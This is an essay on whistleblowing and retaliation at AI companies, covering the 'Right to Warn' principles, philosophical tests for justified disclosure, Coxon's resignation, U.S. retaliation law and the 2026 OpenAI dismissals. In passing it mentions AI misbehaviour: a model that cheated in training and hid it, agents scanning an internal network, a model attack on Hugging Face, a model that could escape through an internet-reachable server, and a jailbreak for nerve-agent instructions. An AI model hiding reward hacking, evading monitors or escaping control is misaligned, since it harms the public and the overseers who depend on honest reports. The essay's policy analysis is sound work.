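In July the Washington Post reported that anonymous whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive government whistleblower rewards. US law can void such terms. OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process.

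Altman's point that OpenAI had never taken back any equity is a weak defence, because a threat can silence people even if nobody carries it out. An employee with $2 million at stake who sees a 5% chance of losing it faces an expected loss of $100,000 for publishing one critical post. The secrecy clause also made the practice hard to expose. People who signed could not describe the agreement, so outsiders had to learn of it from a leak or from someone willing to risk the money.

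### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of them withheld their names. They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal conduct, while many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

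1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and it will not punish such criticism by withholding vested equity or other earned benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns about risks with the board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has the right expertise.
3. It will support open criticism and let staff raise these concerns with the public too, provided they protect trade secrets.
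4. It will not retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The signatories accepted that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. They wrote that once a company had an adequate anonymous process for raising concerns, staff should try it before going public.

Companies have gone furthest on the first principle. OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement terms, and Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy not to use such terms in ways that would discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns. But Meta has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against a former director. Companies have only partly adopted the second principle, because their anonymous reporting lines reach only the company itself, while the letter asked for a single process that would also reach regulators and independent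 experts.

Practice may be ahead of policy on the third, since more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier" in 2026. No leading developer appears to have accepted the fourth, which is the most demanding because it would cover secrets as well as opinions, and because the employee would presumably decide when the other processes had failed.

### The case for confidentiality

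An ordinary confidentiality agreement is easier to defend than a lifelong ban on criticism, because disclosing some information could cause harm. Details of how a company guards its model's weights could help someone steal them. The thief could then run the model without the developer's monitoring and train it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and nobody could recall the copy. A technical report on what a model knows about viruses may contain dangerous instructions. Safety test questions also need protection, because a model trained on them may pass without being safe.

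Trade secrets have commercial value because a company has less reason to pay for research that its rivals can copy. They can also matter for safety, because if a leaked training method lets three more companies build equally capable models, it speeds up the AI race that many leakers want to slow.

Confidentiality also helps people speak openly. When responders at OpenAI saw agents scanning the internal network in June 2026, they had to discuss what might be happening before they could be sure. People who expect to read their guesses in a newspaper will write fewer of them down. After a leak, managers may also invite fewer people to the next meeting, so fewer will know about the next danger. NASA's reporting system for pilots also depends on confidentiality to encourage openness.

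These reasons justify protecting particular information, but not everything that would embarrass the company. An employee can reveal that a company skipped a test without revealing the test questions. Katyal argues that companies' claims to own their algorithms are a central obstacle to holding the companies accountable, because those claims prevent courts and outsiders from examining how the algorithms work. If the company alone decides what counts as a trade secret, it can use legitimate reasons for secrecy to conceal its mistakes.

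### De George and Davis on justified whistleblowing

The philosopher Richard De George set out the best-known conditions for whistleblowing in the early 1980s. One of his main examples was the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a crash from behind. He thought an employee may go public if the first three of these conditions hold, and must do so if all five hold:

1. The company's product or policy will do serious harm to its employees or the public.
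2. The employee has reported the danger to their immediate superior.
3. If the superior did nothing effective, the employee has tried every other route inside the company, including the board.
4. The employee has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that the danger is serious and likely.
5. The employee has good reason to think that going public will bring the necessary change, and that the chance of success is worth the personal risk.

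Michael Davis, another philosopher, objected in 1996 that these conditions don't fit many of the people we admire as whistleblowers. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, argued against launching Challenger in January 1986. He testified about this only after the shuttle had broken apart and killed seven astronauts, when it was too late to prevent the harm he had warned about.

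Davis argued that the duty comes from complicity. Employees must reveal what they have learned through their work if they joined the organisation voluntarily, believe it is doing serious moral wrong, and believe their own work will contribute to that wrong unless they speak. Both beliefs must be justified and true. The employee may tell the public or a suitable representative of the public, such as a regulator. On this view, Boisjoly had to testify, even if his testimony would save no one, because his silence would have helped his employer mislead the investigators.

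### A danger that nobody has proved

Suppose an evaluator thinks a model her company is about to release would probably help a beginner make a dangerous virus. Her test results suggest it would, but two colleagues interpret them differently, and releasing the model would break no law.

Neither philosopher requires the company to have broken a law. De George would allow the employee to go public once she has taken the matter as far as the board. She probably has no duty to do so, because evidence that divides the experts would not convince an impartial observer. His conditions work less well for a danger that is unlikely but enormous. A 10% chance of 100,000 deaths is worse, on average, than a car that is certain to kill fifty people, but only the car clearly meets his requirement that the danger be likely.

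On Davis's account, whether an employee has a duty to speak depends on how her company handled the uncertainty about the model. If its leaders read the tests, looked for more evidence and came to a different view from hers, they may be mistaken without doing serious wrong, and she has no duty to speak. If they ignored the tests to meet a launch date, they acted wrongly even if the model turns out to be harmless. This makes the account useful for AI, because an employee can sometimes recognise recklessness long before anyone can prove the danger. But she may not know the leaders' reasons, and if she is mistaken about them, Davis's account says she has no duty.

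### A leak that would spread the danger

Suppose an employee discovers a way around a released model's safeguards that makes the model give working instructions for a nerve agent. The company plans to fix the problem in three months. Publishing the method would prove the danger is real, but it would also let anyone use it.

Suppose there is a 1% chance each month that a criminal will find the method independently and use it. If the employee stays silent, the risk over three months is about 3%. Publishing the method might force a fix within a week, but if there is a 20% chance that somebody uses it during that week, publishing is much worse than silence. Reporting the method confidentially to a government body that gets the problem fixed in a month would cut the risk to about 1%.

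Neither list of conditions explicitly requires a disclosure to do less harm than silence, but disclosures about AI need to meet that condition. De George's demand for convincing evidence could even lead an employee to reveal too much, because the most convincing proof that safeguards fail is the method for defeating them. Davis makes this easier to avoid by letting the employee tell someone who acts for the public. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, could test the method and confirm that it works, and the employee could then warn the public that the safeguards fail without explaining how. If no such body will act, nobody can check the employee's warning unless the employee also reveals the method, which anyone could then misuse.

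### Telling an outside evaluator too much

A third employee is helping an outside group test a new model. The company has agreed to show the group the finished model but not its training records. The employee knows that the model cheated repeatedly in training and learned to hide it, and tells the group, whose members have signed their own confidentiality agreements.

This disclosure spreads the information much less than a newspaper story would, and it reaches people who can judge it. It still breaks the company's rules, and De George would want the employee to ask the company to share the records first. Asking may take only a day, and the company might agree. But if the evaluators publish their conclusions tomorrow, the records may arrive too late.

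Davis's account gives the employee a better argument. If the evaluators publish a reassuring report because they don't know about the cheating, the employee will have helped to mislead the public, as Boisjoly would have by staying silent. But limiting what evaluators see isn't always deceptive. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack stated the limits of their inquiry, so readers could allow for those limits. The employee's case is strongest when the missing fact would change the evaluators' conclusion and readers wouldn't know it was missing.

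Bommasani and colleagues recommend legal "safe harbors" for outside evaluators, but these would not by themselves protect an employee who talked to an evaluator. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for violating what it called "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

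### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he had resigned. Revkin (2026) reproduces his posts in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*. Coxon wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself, and that the people building it sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that executives who sounded measured in the press had expressed fear to him in private.

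The posts had more than 115 million views by the next day. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, giving up equity that would have started to vest two months later, though he kept his equity in OpenAI. Kokotajlo, by contrast, had risked losing money he had already earned.

Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of a specific violation. He told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners. He also did not call its safety work fake. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he argued that the work was inadequate given the pressure on the companies, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

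The harm Coxon feared is as serious as any could be, so it meets De George's condition on seriousness. It is not publicly known whether he first raised his concern inside Anthropic. Doing so might have made little difference, because he objected to the company's whole strategy, which its leaders had chosen knowing the risks. A reporting channel is a poor way to challenge such a choice, although De George would probably still want an employee to try.

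Coxon published no documents, so he did not meet the condition on evidence. But others could check his claim that people building AI privately fear it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. His reply confirmed what insiders believe, but it is weaker evidence that their beliefs are correct.

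Coxon could not have counted on much effect, since he was little known until he resigned. *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026) reports that three senators with very different views on AI backed the same bill afterwards. *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) reports that within days Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk said they agreed that AI development needed to slow down. It is hard to tell how much of this Coxon caused, because the Hugging Face attack and "Pacing the Frontier" had come only weeks before. On De George's account, then, Coxon may have been entitled to speak if he had tried the internal routes, but he had no duty to do so.

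Davis's account fits Coxon better in one respect, because pretraining research makes models more capable and he was therefore contributing directly to the race he thought was wrong. Resigning ended that contribution but did not undo three years of work. The account is harder to apply because people disagree about whether the race is a serious moral wrong. Coxon said that many people at Anthropic believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they must get there first. Hubinger shared much of Coxon's fear and kept his job. Better evidence about the danger would not settle their disagreement, because it is partly about what a person should do when competitors will continue regardless.

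On 5 October Coxon testified before the New York City Council at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin. Stan (2026), in *'More likely than not that humanity loses control'*, reports that Coxon appeared voluntarily, while Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, testified under subpoena. Coxon repeated that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI. He also told the council that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that staff no longer check it very carefully. The claim about code was less dramatic but more useful, because he had learned it through his work and a legislator could ask the companies for records to check it.

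Turner had tried harder to use internal routes, at least on the public record. He told the council that he had sent Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight measures to try to stop Google's deal with the Pentagon. Google signed the deal while senior policy staff were still reviewing his proposals. An employee who has raised concerns this way has a much better claim to have given the company a chance to respond.

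### Whether to leave or stay

Coxon ended his posts by asking researchers at other AI companies whether they should keep their heads down or call for different conditions. Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, went further in an open letter to them on 8 October. In *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'* (2026), he argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. If he is right, even a safety researcher may contribute to the harm, much as Davis describes.

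Bengio also wrote that he had spent years playing down the dangers of his own research because he loved doing it. Employees with unvested equity have another reason to persuade themselves that staying is right. Bengio was inviting readers to join groups like LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build safer AI, so he has an interest of his own, though that doesn't make his argument wrong.

The main reply is that people who leave lose their access and influence. Bengio accepts that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. Nobody outside OpenAI could have spotted the agents' message board in May 2026, and a former employee can't halt a training run. Departures also change who remains. Suppose two people on a team are worried enough about safety that each has a 50% chance of objecting when a test goes wrong. The chance that at least one objects is 75%. If both leave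 and their replacements each have a 10% chance of objecting, the chance of at least one objection falls to 19%.

This matters most for people who test or monitor models. When someone in Coxon's kind of job leaves, the company mainly loses work that would have made its models more capable, and it may soon hire a replacement. It loses less safety expertise than when an evaluator leaves.

But access doesn't guarantee influence. The two OpenAI employees who complained about weak monitoring could write directly to top executives, but the tests still went ahead. In a passage Bengio quotes, Coxon told *Time* that many of his colleagues had accepted the race as inevitable and were just trying to make their own work as safe as possible. People who do that and never object give up much of the influence they stayed to have.

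Staff can also speak publicly without resigning. Hubinger's reply to Coxon was persuasive partly because he still worked at Anthropic and had no obvious reason to exaggerate its problems. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, notes that this support from key staff set Coxon's resignation apart from earlier ones. Speaking out while employed depends on the company tolerating it, and a less senior employee might reasonably doubt that it would.

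Joe Benton took a middle course when he left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR, an outside evaluator. He writes in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that competition pushes every frontier developer to spend too little on safety. At METR he can examine models from several companies, and his career doesn't depend on any one of them. But METR usually needs a company's permission to see what an employee sees every day.

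Someone who stays at a company to change it can set a deadline for the change. An engineer might give herself six months to get the monitoring fixed, write down what would count as success, and show what she wrote to a friend outside the company. If she extends the deadline a second time, the friend can ask her why.

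## Retaliation and how it is proved

Retaliation is harm, such as dismissal, done to an employee because they raised a concern. Most of the difficulty in court is in proving that the concern caused the harm, since companies dismiss people for many reasons and someone who raised a concern may also have broken a rule.

### The elements of retaliation

US retaliation laws differ in detail, but an employee generally has to prove four things:

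1. They did something the law protects. Many warnings from AI staff may not qualify.
2. The employer knew or suspected that they had done it.
3. The employer then treated them worse.
4. The protected act caused this treatment, or helped to cause it.

Knowledge can be hard to prove when the report was anonymous. If a manager guesses who sent it and punishes that person, the employee has to prove that the manager guessed. The person who signs the dismissal may also be unaware of the report and acting on advice from someone who knows about it.

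Dismissal is the clearest form of worse treatment, but there are many others. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects people at publicly traded companies who report fraud, also forbids employers to demote, suspend, threaten or harass them. An AI company could take a researcher off a project, cut their computing power, or remove their access to a model they need for their work. It could also give them a bad reference after they leave, or keep them out of a share sale.

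Small losses like these are harder to prove because each may have an innocent explanation. For example, a security team might restrict access to a model for everyone who doesn't need it. In 2006 the Supreme Court considered the case of a railway worker whose employer moved her from driving a forklift to heavier, dirtier track work at the same pay after she complained of sex discrimination. The Court held that under discrimination law, an employer's act can count as retaliation if it might dissuade a reasonable worker from complaining. By that standard, taking a researcher off the project they joined the company to work on could well count, even if their salary stays the same.

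Few employers admit to retaliation, so employees usually have to rely on circumstantial evidence. It would help to show a good performance review just before the report and a bad one just after, or a colleague who kept their job after doing what the employee was supposedly dismissed for. Timing is the most obvious clue, but it can mislead. Suppose a company dismisses 5% of its researchers each year for ordinary reasons. Each researcher has about a 0.6% chance of being dismissed in any given six weeks, so a dismissal within six weeks of a report looks suspicious. But if 300 researchers each report a concern, about two will be dismissed within six weeks by coincidence. Safety staff at AI companies raise concerns as part of their work, so almost any dismissal of a safety researcher will come soon after they have raised one.

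### Two tests of cause

Under the but-for test, the employee must show that the employer would not have acted as it did if the employee had not made the report. The report does not have to be the only cause. The Supreme Court applied this test in 2013 to people who say their employer punished them for complaining of discrimination, and OSHA uses it for workers who complain about hazards.

Under the contributing-factor test, the employee has to show only that the report was one of the causes of the employer's action. The burden then shifts to the employer, which must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same thing anyway. This is a higher standard than the employee's, whose claim need only be more likely than not. Congress wrote this test into a law that protects airline workers, and Sarbanes-Oxley borrows it. Herbst, Ashmore and Korenbaum (2025), lawyers for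 a dismissed bank employee, told the Supreme Court that it governs whistleblower claims in a variety of industries, which include nuclear power.

The main argument for shifting the burden of proof to the employer is that the employer has the evidence. It holds the emails, the personnel files and the records of how it treated other people, while a dismissed employee often loses access to all of these the same day. Employers worry that someone who expects to be dismissed for poor work could file a report first for protection. A company can respond with records of the poor work from before the report, so the burden is hardest to meet for employers who kept no records.

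### Murray v. UBS

Trevor Murray was a research strategist at the bank UBS, where he wrote about bonds backed by commercial mortgages. Securities rules required him to certify that his reports were independent and gave his own views. According to Justia's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), two leaders of the desk that traded these bonds pressed him to make his reports more supportive of their business. He told his supervisor, who warned him not to alienate the desk. The supervisor, who had recently given Murray a strong review, later recommended removing him from his position. The trading desk didn't accept him as a transfer, and UBS fired him in 2012.

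A jury awarded Murray $903,300. UBS argued that he had no evidence of hostility from his supervisor. In 2022 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, threw out the verdict because the trial judge had not required the jury to find "retaliatory intent".

In February 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision, holding that an employee suing under Sarbanes-Oxley must prove that the report contributed to the dismissal, but not that the employer acted out of ill will. UBS had warned that innocent employers would then lose cases over legitimate decisions. The justices answered that such employers can still win by proving they would have done the same if the employee had reported nothing. According to JD Supra, UBS could not have defended itself by showing that it thought Murray would be happier in a job without securities rules. Similarly, a manager who moves an evaluator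 to a worse job after she complains, to spare her an awkward relationship with her team, may have retaliated despite meaning well.

The justices did not settle what "contributing factor" means. The trial judge had told the jury that Murray's report counted if it "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss him. In February 2025 the Second Circuit ruled two to one that this instruction was too loose, and threw out the verdict again. Judge Michael Park wrote that a factor must "actually cause or help cause" the dismissal (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2025). The ruling also spared UBS $1.77 million in legal bills.

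UBS (2025) argued that under the looser wording, a report might count even if it had only delayed the dismissal. For example, a manager who is ready to dismiss someone in March might wait until May because the employee has just filed a report. The report would have affected the decision, but in the employee's favour. This objection is reasonable, although such cases are probably rare. Murray asked the Supreme Court to decide between the two definitions, and it declined in November 2025 (SCOTUSblog, *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*, 2025). He had already won before a jury and in an earlier Supreme Court ruling, but he still had no award more than thirteen years after his dismissal.

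### One dismissal under both tests

Suppose an evaluator tells a regulator that her company skipped a required safety test, and the law protects her for making that report. Two months later, the company's security team finds that she sent confidential slides to her personal email account so she could work on them at home. Her director dismisses her, writing to human resources that sending the slides was serious and that her report to the regulator had made it impossible to trust her. Ten other employees had previously sent similar files home. The company dismissed seven of them and warned the other three.

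Under the but-for test, she has to show that she would probably have kept her job if she had not gone to the regulator. The company dismissed 70% of the people who did what it says it dismissed her for, so a jury that relied on this record would find only a 30% chance that she would have kept her job, and she would lose.

Under the contributing-factor test, the director's message is good evidence that her report helped cause her dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Courts don't attach a number to that standard, but suppose this jury needs to be at least 75% sure. The company's record leaves the jury only 70% sure, so she wins.

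The result depends on how the company treated other people. If it had dismissed nearly all of them, she would lose under either test:

| Chance that the company would have dismissed her anyway | But-for test | Contributing-factor test |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | She wins | She wins |
| 70% | She loses | She wins |
| 95% | She loses | She loses |

The choice of test matters most to employees who have also done something wrong. That probably includes many whistleblowers, since people who want to prove a danger are often tempted to copy files. Under both tests, an employee would lose if nobody involved in the dismissal had known about her report.

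### The dismissals of October 2026

Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni worked on safety at OpenAI. Korbak was the technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which Balesni also worked on. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

On September 1, The Information, a technology news site, reported concerns that OpenAI's Astra model would be harder to monitor. On September 9, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to the company about reports that it might have limited the independent investigation. Three days later, Sam Altman publicly promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.

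The Wall Street Journal reported the three dismissals on 1 October. OpenAI explained that the researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. A week later they published a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, denied leaking to The Information and described what each of them had been doing:

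- Korbak had been in close contact with METR, which he thought essential to building trust. OpenAI was still writing its rules for such an investigation, and he wrote that he made every effort to follow them as they then stood.
- Balesni had been working with people at other companies on a joint commitment to keep models monitorable, meaning that people can check a model's reasoning for signs of trouble. He wrote that board members and senior executives knew about this, that he checked in with his managers, and that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
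- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but it didn't. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, adds the reasons Korbak and Wang say OpenAI gave for dismissing them. Korbak says he was told, only verbally, that it was for the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the reason given was the executive's email. Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

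OpenAI rejects this. On 9 October it said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack. It gave no details of the violations.

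Later in the month, reports emerged that OpenAI had dismissed the three after checking their personal phones and finding that their chats with Ryan Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, were set to delete automatically. Greenblatt was one of the outside researchers who had investigated the attack. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports this and the dismissed researchers' reply that they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside. On 29 October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked Altman to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information. They also sent 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November.

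Self-deleting messages may leave OpenAI unable to show what the researchers wrote, and the researchers unable to show that it was harmless. Many people use the setting simply for privacy, but a company investigating a leak has reason to ask why staff would discuss sensitive work in messages that leave no record.

Some other evidence supports the researchers. Two of them had worked on an investigation that embarrassed OpenAI, and the company dismissed them about five weeks after the results came out. If Korbak's account is accurate, the reason he was given concerned his contact with an outside safety group. On the other hand, OpenAI had invited that group in, and the three researchers describe quite different conduct, which could fit an investigation that found several separate breaches. OpenAI also kept hundreds of employees who had spoken publicly. By the letter's count, 394 of them signed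 "Pacing the Frontier", but this is only weak evidence of tolerance because the company had endorsed the statement.

Two of the four elements are clear for Korbak. Dismissal is worse treatment, and OpenAI knew about his work with METR because it had assigned him to it. The parties dispute why he was dismissed, and a court would also have to decide whether any of his conversations were legally protected. If they were, OpenAI would need to distinguish how he talked to METR from the fact that he talked to METR at all.

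Outsiders still don't know what information OpenAI was concerned about, which written rules applied at the time, or whether other employees had done the same and kept their jobs. Casar and his colleagues asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. OpenAI may have good reasons to be vague, since details could expose secrets or become evidence in a lawsuit, but its vagueness leaves the public with little more than the researchers' account.

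### Two earlier dismissals at OpenAI

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. Sayidali and colleagues, who argue for stronger whistleblower laws, write that the dismissal came within weeks of her objecting and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and that she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex. She called the accusation "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*.

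OpenAI's stated reason here is unrelated to her objections, so the two accounts are easier to tell apart. It would help to know when the colleague complained, who investigated, and whether the investigator knew about her objections, but none of this is public. If the complaint came before her objections and the investigator didn't know about the launch dispute, that would count heavily in OpenAI's favour. She could also have been right about the launch and still have treated a colleague badly.

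Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI until April 2024, when The Information reported that the company had dismissed him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaks. OpenAI had investigated internally, but Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Researchers* noted that it was unclear what the two were accused of leaking.

Aschenbrenner gave his side in a podcast interview that June, which *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn* discusses. He had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important secrets. After a security incident, he sent the memo to some board members, and human resources gave him a warning for doing so. The alleged leak was a document about preparing for AGI that he had shared with three outside researchers for comments, after removing what he thought was sensitive. He said the company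 told him the memo was why it was firing him rather than giving him another warning. OpenAI told The New York Times that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

If his account is right, the memo was both a contributing factor and a but-for cause, because he would have received only a warning for the document alone. He might still have had no legal claim, since a memo about weak security doesn't necessarily report a breach of law. There is also a third possible motive. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* mentions a report that he was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. Dismissing him for that alliance may have been unfair, but whistleblower laws don't generally forbid it.

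### Why a lawful dismissal can silence colleagues

A jury has to decide whether retaliation is more likely than not, but a much smaller chance of it can deter a colleague from reporting a problem. Someone who thinks there is a one in four chance that the company punished a whistleblower may reasonably keep quiet, even though it probably didn't. They also have to decide now, while a court may take years to rule.

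Colleagues usually know less than a jury would about why someone was dismissed. They may know that the person objected and that their account then disappeared, but they can't read the personnel file. An employer with a good reason for the dismissal often can't share it without violating the person's privacy. Sayidali and colleagues argue that when almost nobody can prove a dismissal was retaliation, that itself sends a message to everyone still at the company.

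Unclear rules make the effect worse. An engineer knows what is allowed if the company forbids staff to send test results outside without written approval. But if it dismisses someone for communicating in the wrong way without explaining what was wrong, a careful engineer will avoid all contact with outside evaluators, even contact the company would have welcomed. Korbak and colleagues wrote that "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is".

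Their letter is the main public evidence that the October dismissals frightened people at OpenAI, and the people who wrote it are hardly neutral. Some deterrence is also reasonable, such as discouraging employees from sending a company's training methods to a rival. If nobody who had raised a concern could ever lose their job, employees could file a report and then break rules without fear of dismissal. But it is hard to discourage leaks without also discouraging warnings.

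### How a company could show that a dismissal was fair

The easiest step is to write the rules down in advance. The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Such a policy could name the people a researcher may talk to, the topics that need approval and the messaging apps to use. If a clear policy had existed in September, either Korbak would have known he was breaking it or OpenAI would have found it much harder to say he had broken the rules.

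A company could also have an outsider review a dismissal before it takes effect, whenever the employee has recently raised a safety concern. Some US nuclear plants have a similar safeguard, in which a panel of senior managers checks serious discipline for signs of retaliation. An AI company would do better with someone who doesn't work for it, such as a retired judge whom the board and staff representatives choose together. It could work like this:

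1. The company suspends the employee's access to its systems at once but keeps paying them. This deals with any security risk.
2. It gives the employee its reasons in writing.
3. The reviewer gets the file and finds out who knew about the employee's concern and whether the investigation began before or after it.
4. The reviewer compares the case with how the company treated others who broke the same rule, and interviews the employee.
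5. Within ten working days, the reviewer decides whether the company would have dismissed the person anyway. If not, the dismissal doesn't go ahead.

For a researcher who earns $1 million a year, the two weeks of pay would be about $40,000. That is little compared with what a company loses when a team stops reporting problems. Company lawyers may still resist, because a critical finding would be powerful evidence in a lawsuit.

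The review would convince colleagues only if they trusted the reviewer. A reviewer who relies on the company for further work has a reason to agree with it, and may see only the documents it chooses to hand over. The company could publish how many dismissals the reviewer examined and blocked each year, but a record of thirty approvals out of thirty would reassure few people, even if all thirty dismissals were fair.

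The most helpful step would be to let the dismissed employee decide whether to publish the reviewer's findings, with trade secrets and other people's names removed. The company could then no longer cite the employee's privacy as a reason for silence. An employee who believed they had been treated unfairly would have good reason to publish a favourable finding, and colleagues could draw their own conclusions if the employee chose not to publish.

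## Legal protection for AI staff who report dangers

An employee who can prove that a report led to their dismissal will still lose their case if the law doesn't protect that kind of report. In the United States, most whistleblower laws that apply to private companies protect reports of illegal conduct, but many of the dangers that AI staff worry about don't involve breaking the law. Whistleblower laws also differ in who may report, what they may report, to whom, and what they can recover if the company punishes them.

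Suppose an engineer at a frontier developer in San Francisco learns that next Monday the company will test how well a new model can attack computers, with some of the model's safeguards switched off. She notices that a server in the test network can reach the internet, and she believes the model could use it to break into other companies' systems. On Thursday she warns her manager and a government agency. On Friday the company fires her and admits that the warning was the reason. The only issue is then whether the law protects her warning.

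### Dangers that break no law

No single federal law protects whistleblowers at private companies. Congress has passed separate laws for particular problems, such as Sarbanes-Oxley for fraud at public companies and section 211 for nuclear safety. Section 211 would protect an engineer who warned about a dangerous reactor, but Sayidali and colleagues point out that warnings about AI safety generally fall outside all of these laws. State laws are patchy, and most protect only reports of legal violations.

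She could have trouble arguing that a break-in would be a crime, because the main federal law against hacking mostly punishes intentional break-ins, and a company whose model escapes by accident may not have violated it. As of Thursday, no break-in has happened either. Her legal position might improve if she waited until the model had attacked someone, but her warning would then come too late to prevent the attack.

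Some AI staff may already be protected because their employer sells to the government. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2013 law that protects employees of federal contractors who report wrongdoing or dangers to public health or safety. However, a court might require the danger to have some connection with the contract.

Lawmakers can close the gap by forbidding the dangerous conduct, so that an employee who reports it is reporting a violation, or by protecting reports of danger whether or not the conduct is legal. A ban also gives a regulator something to enforce, but lawmakers have to foresee the danger to write one. Protecting reports of danger also covers unforeseen problems.

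### "Substantial and specific danger"

Lawmakers who want to protect reports of dangers that break no law usually borrow a phrase from civil service law. Since 1978 that law has protected federal employees who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". In 2010 a federal appeals court said that judging such a danger involves considering how likely the harm is, how soon it may happen, and how serious it would be. The case concerned the chief of the US Park Police, whom the government had dismissed after she told the Washington Post that a shortage of officers was putting the public at risk.

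The engineer does well on some of this because she can name the server, the test and the date, which makes the danger specific and close. Jacob Coxon's warning that AI companies were gambling with everyone's lives described a far greater harm, but a court might well find it too general.

It is harder to say whether the danger she fears is substantial. If the model has a 10% chance of reaching a hospital's computers, most people would probably agree that public safety is at stake. If it could reach only a company that stores software, as in the Hugging Face attack, the likely harm is stolen data and several days of repairs. A court might not consider that a danger to health or safety. Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not required a catastrophe, but this doesn't settle whether purely digital harm is enough.

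### What SB 53 lets staff report

California's SB 53 mainly protects "covered employees", the staff responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI thinks a court could read this to include anyone who works on information security, or to include only a few members of the safety team. An engineer who designs tests of dangerous capabilities is very likely covered, but one who maintains the servers and happens to notice a danger may not be. Contractors have no protection under SB 53 unless they can persuade a court that they are really employees, even though AI companies often rely on them for safety testing.

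A covered employee may report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public, but only if it results from a catastrophic risk, with its threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. According to the definitions that FindLaw publishes, the risk must also be foreseeable and material, and the model must do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
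- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The engineer fears the kind of incident the law covers, but it may not be large enough. The known damage from the attack on Hugging Face was far below $1 billion. To qualify for protection, she would need reasonable cause to believe that the model might do something like shut down a power grid.

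The threshold of more than 50 deaths also produces odd results because it sets no clear rule for how likely the harm must be. SB 53 could protect a warning about a 1% chance of killing 60 people (0.6 expected deaths) but not a warning about a 10% chance of killing 40 (four expected deaths). The Institute for Law & AI calls the threshold unprecedented and notes that in some other states significant harm to one person can be enough.

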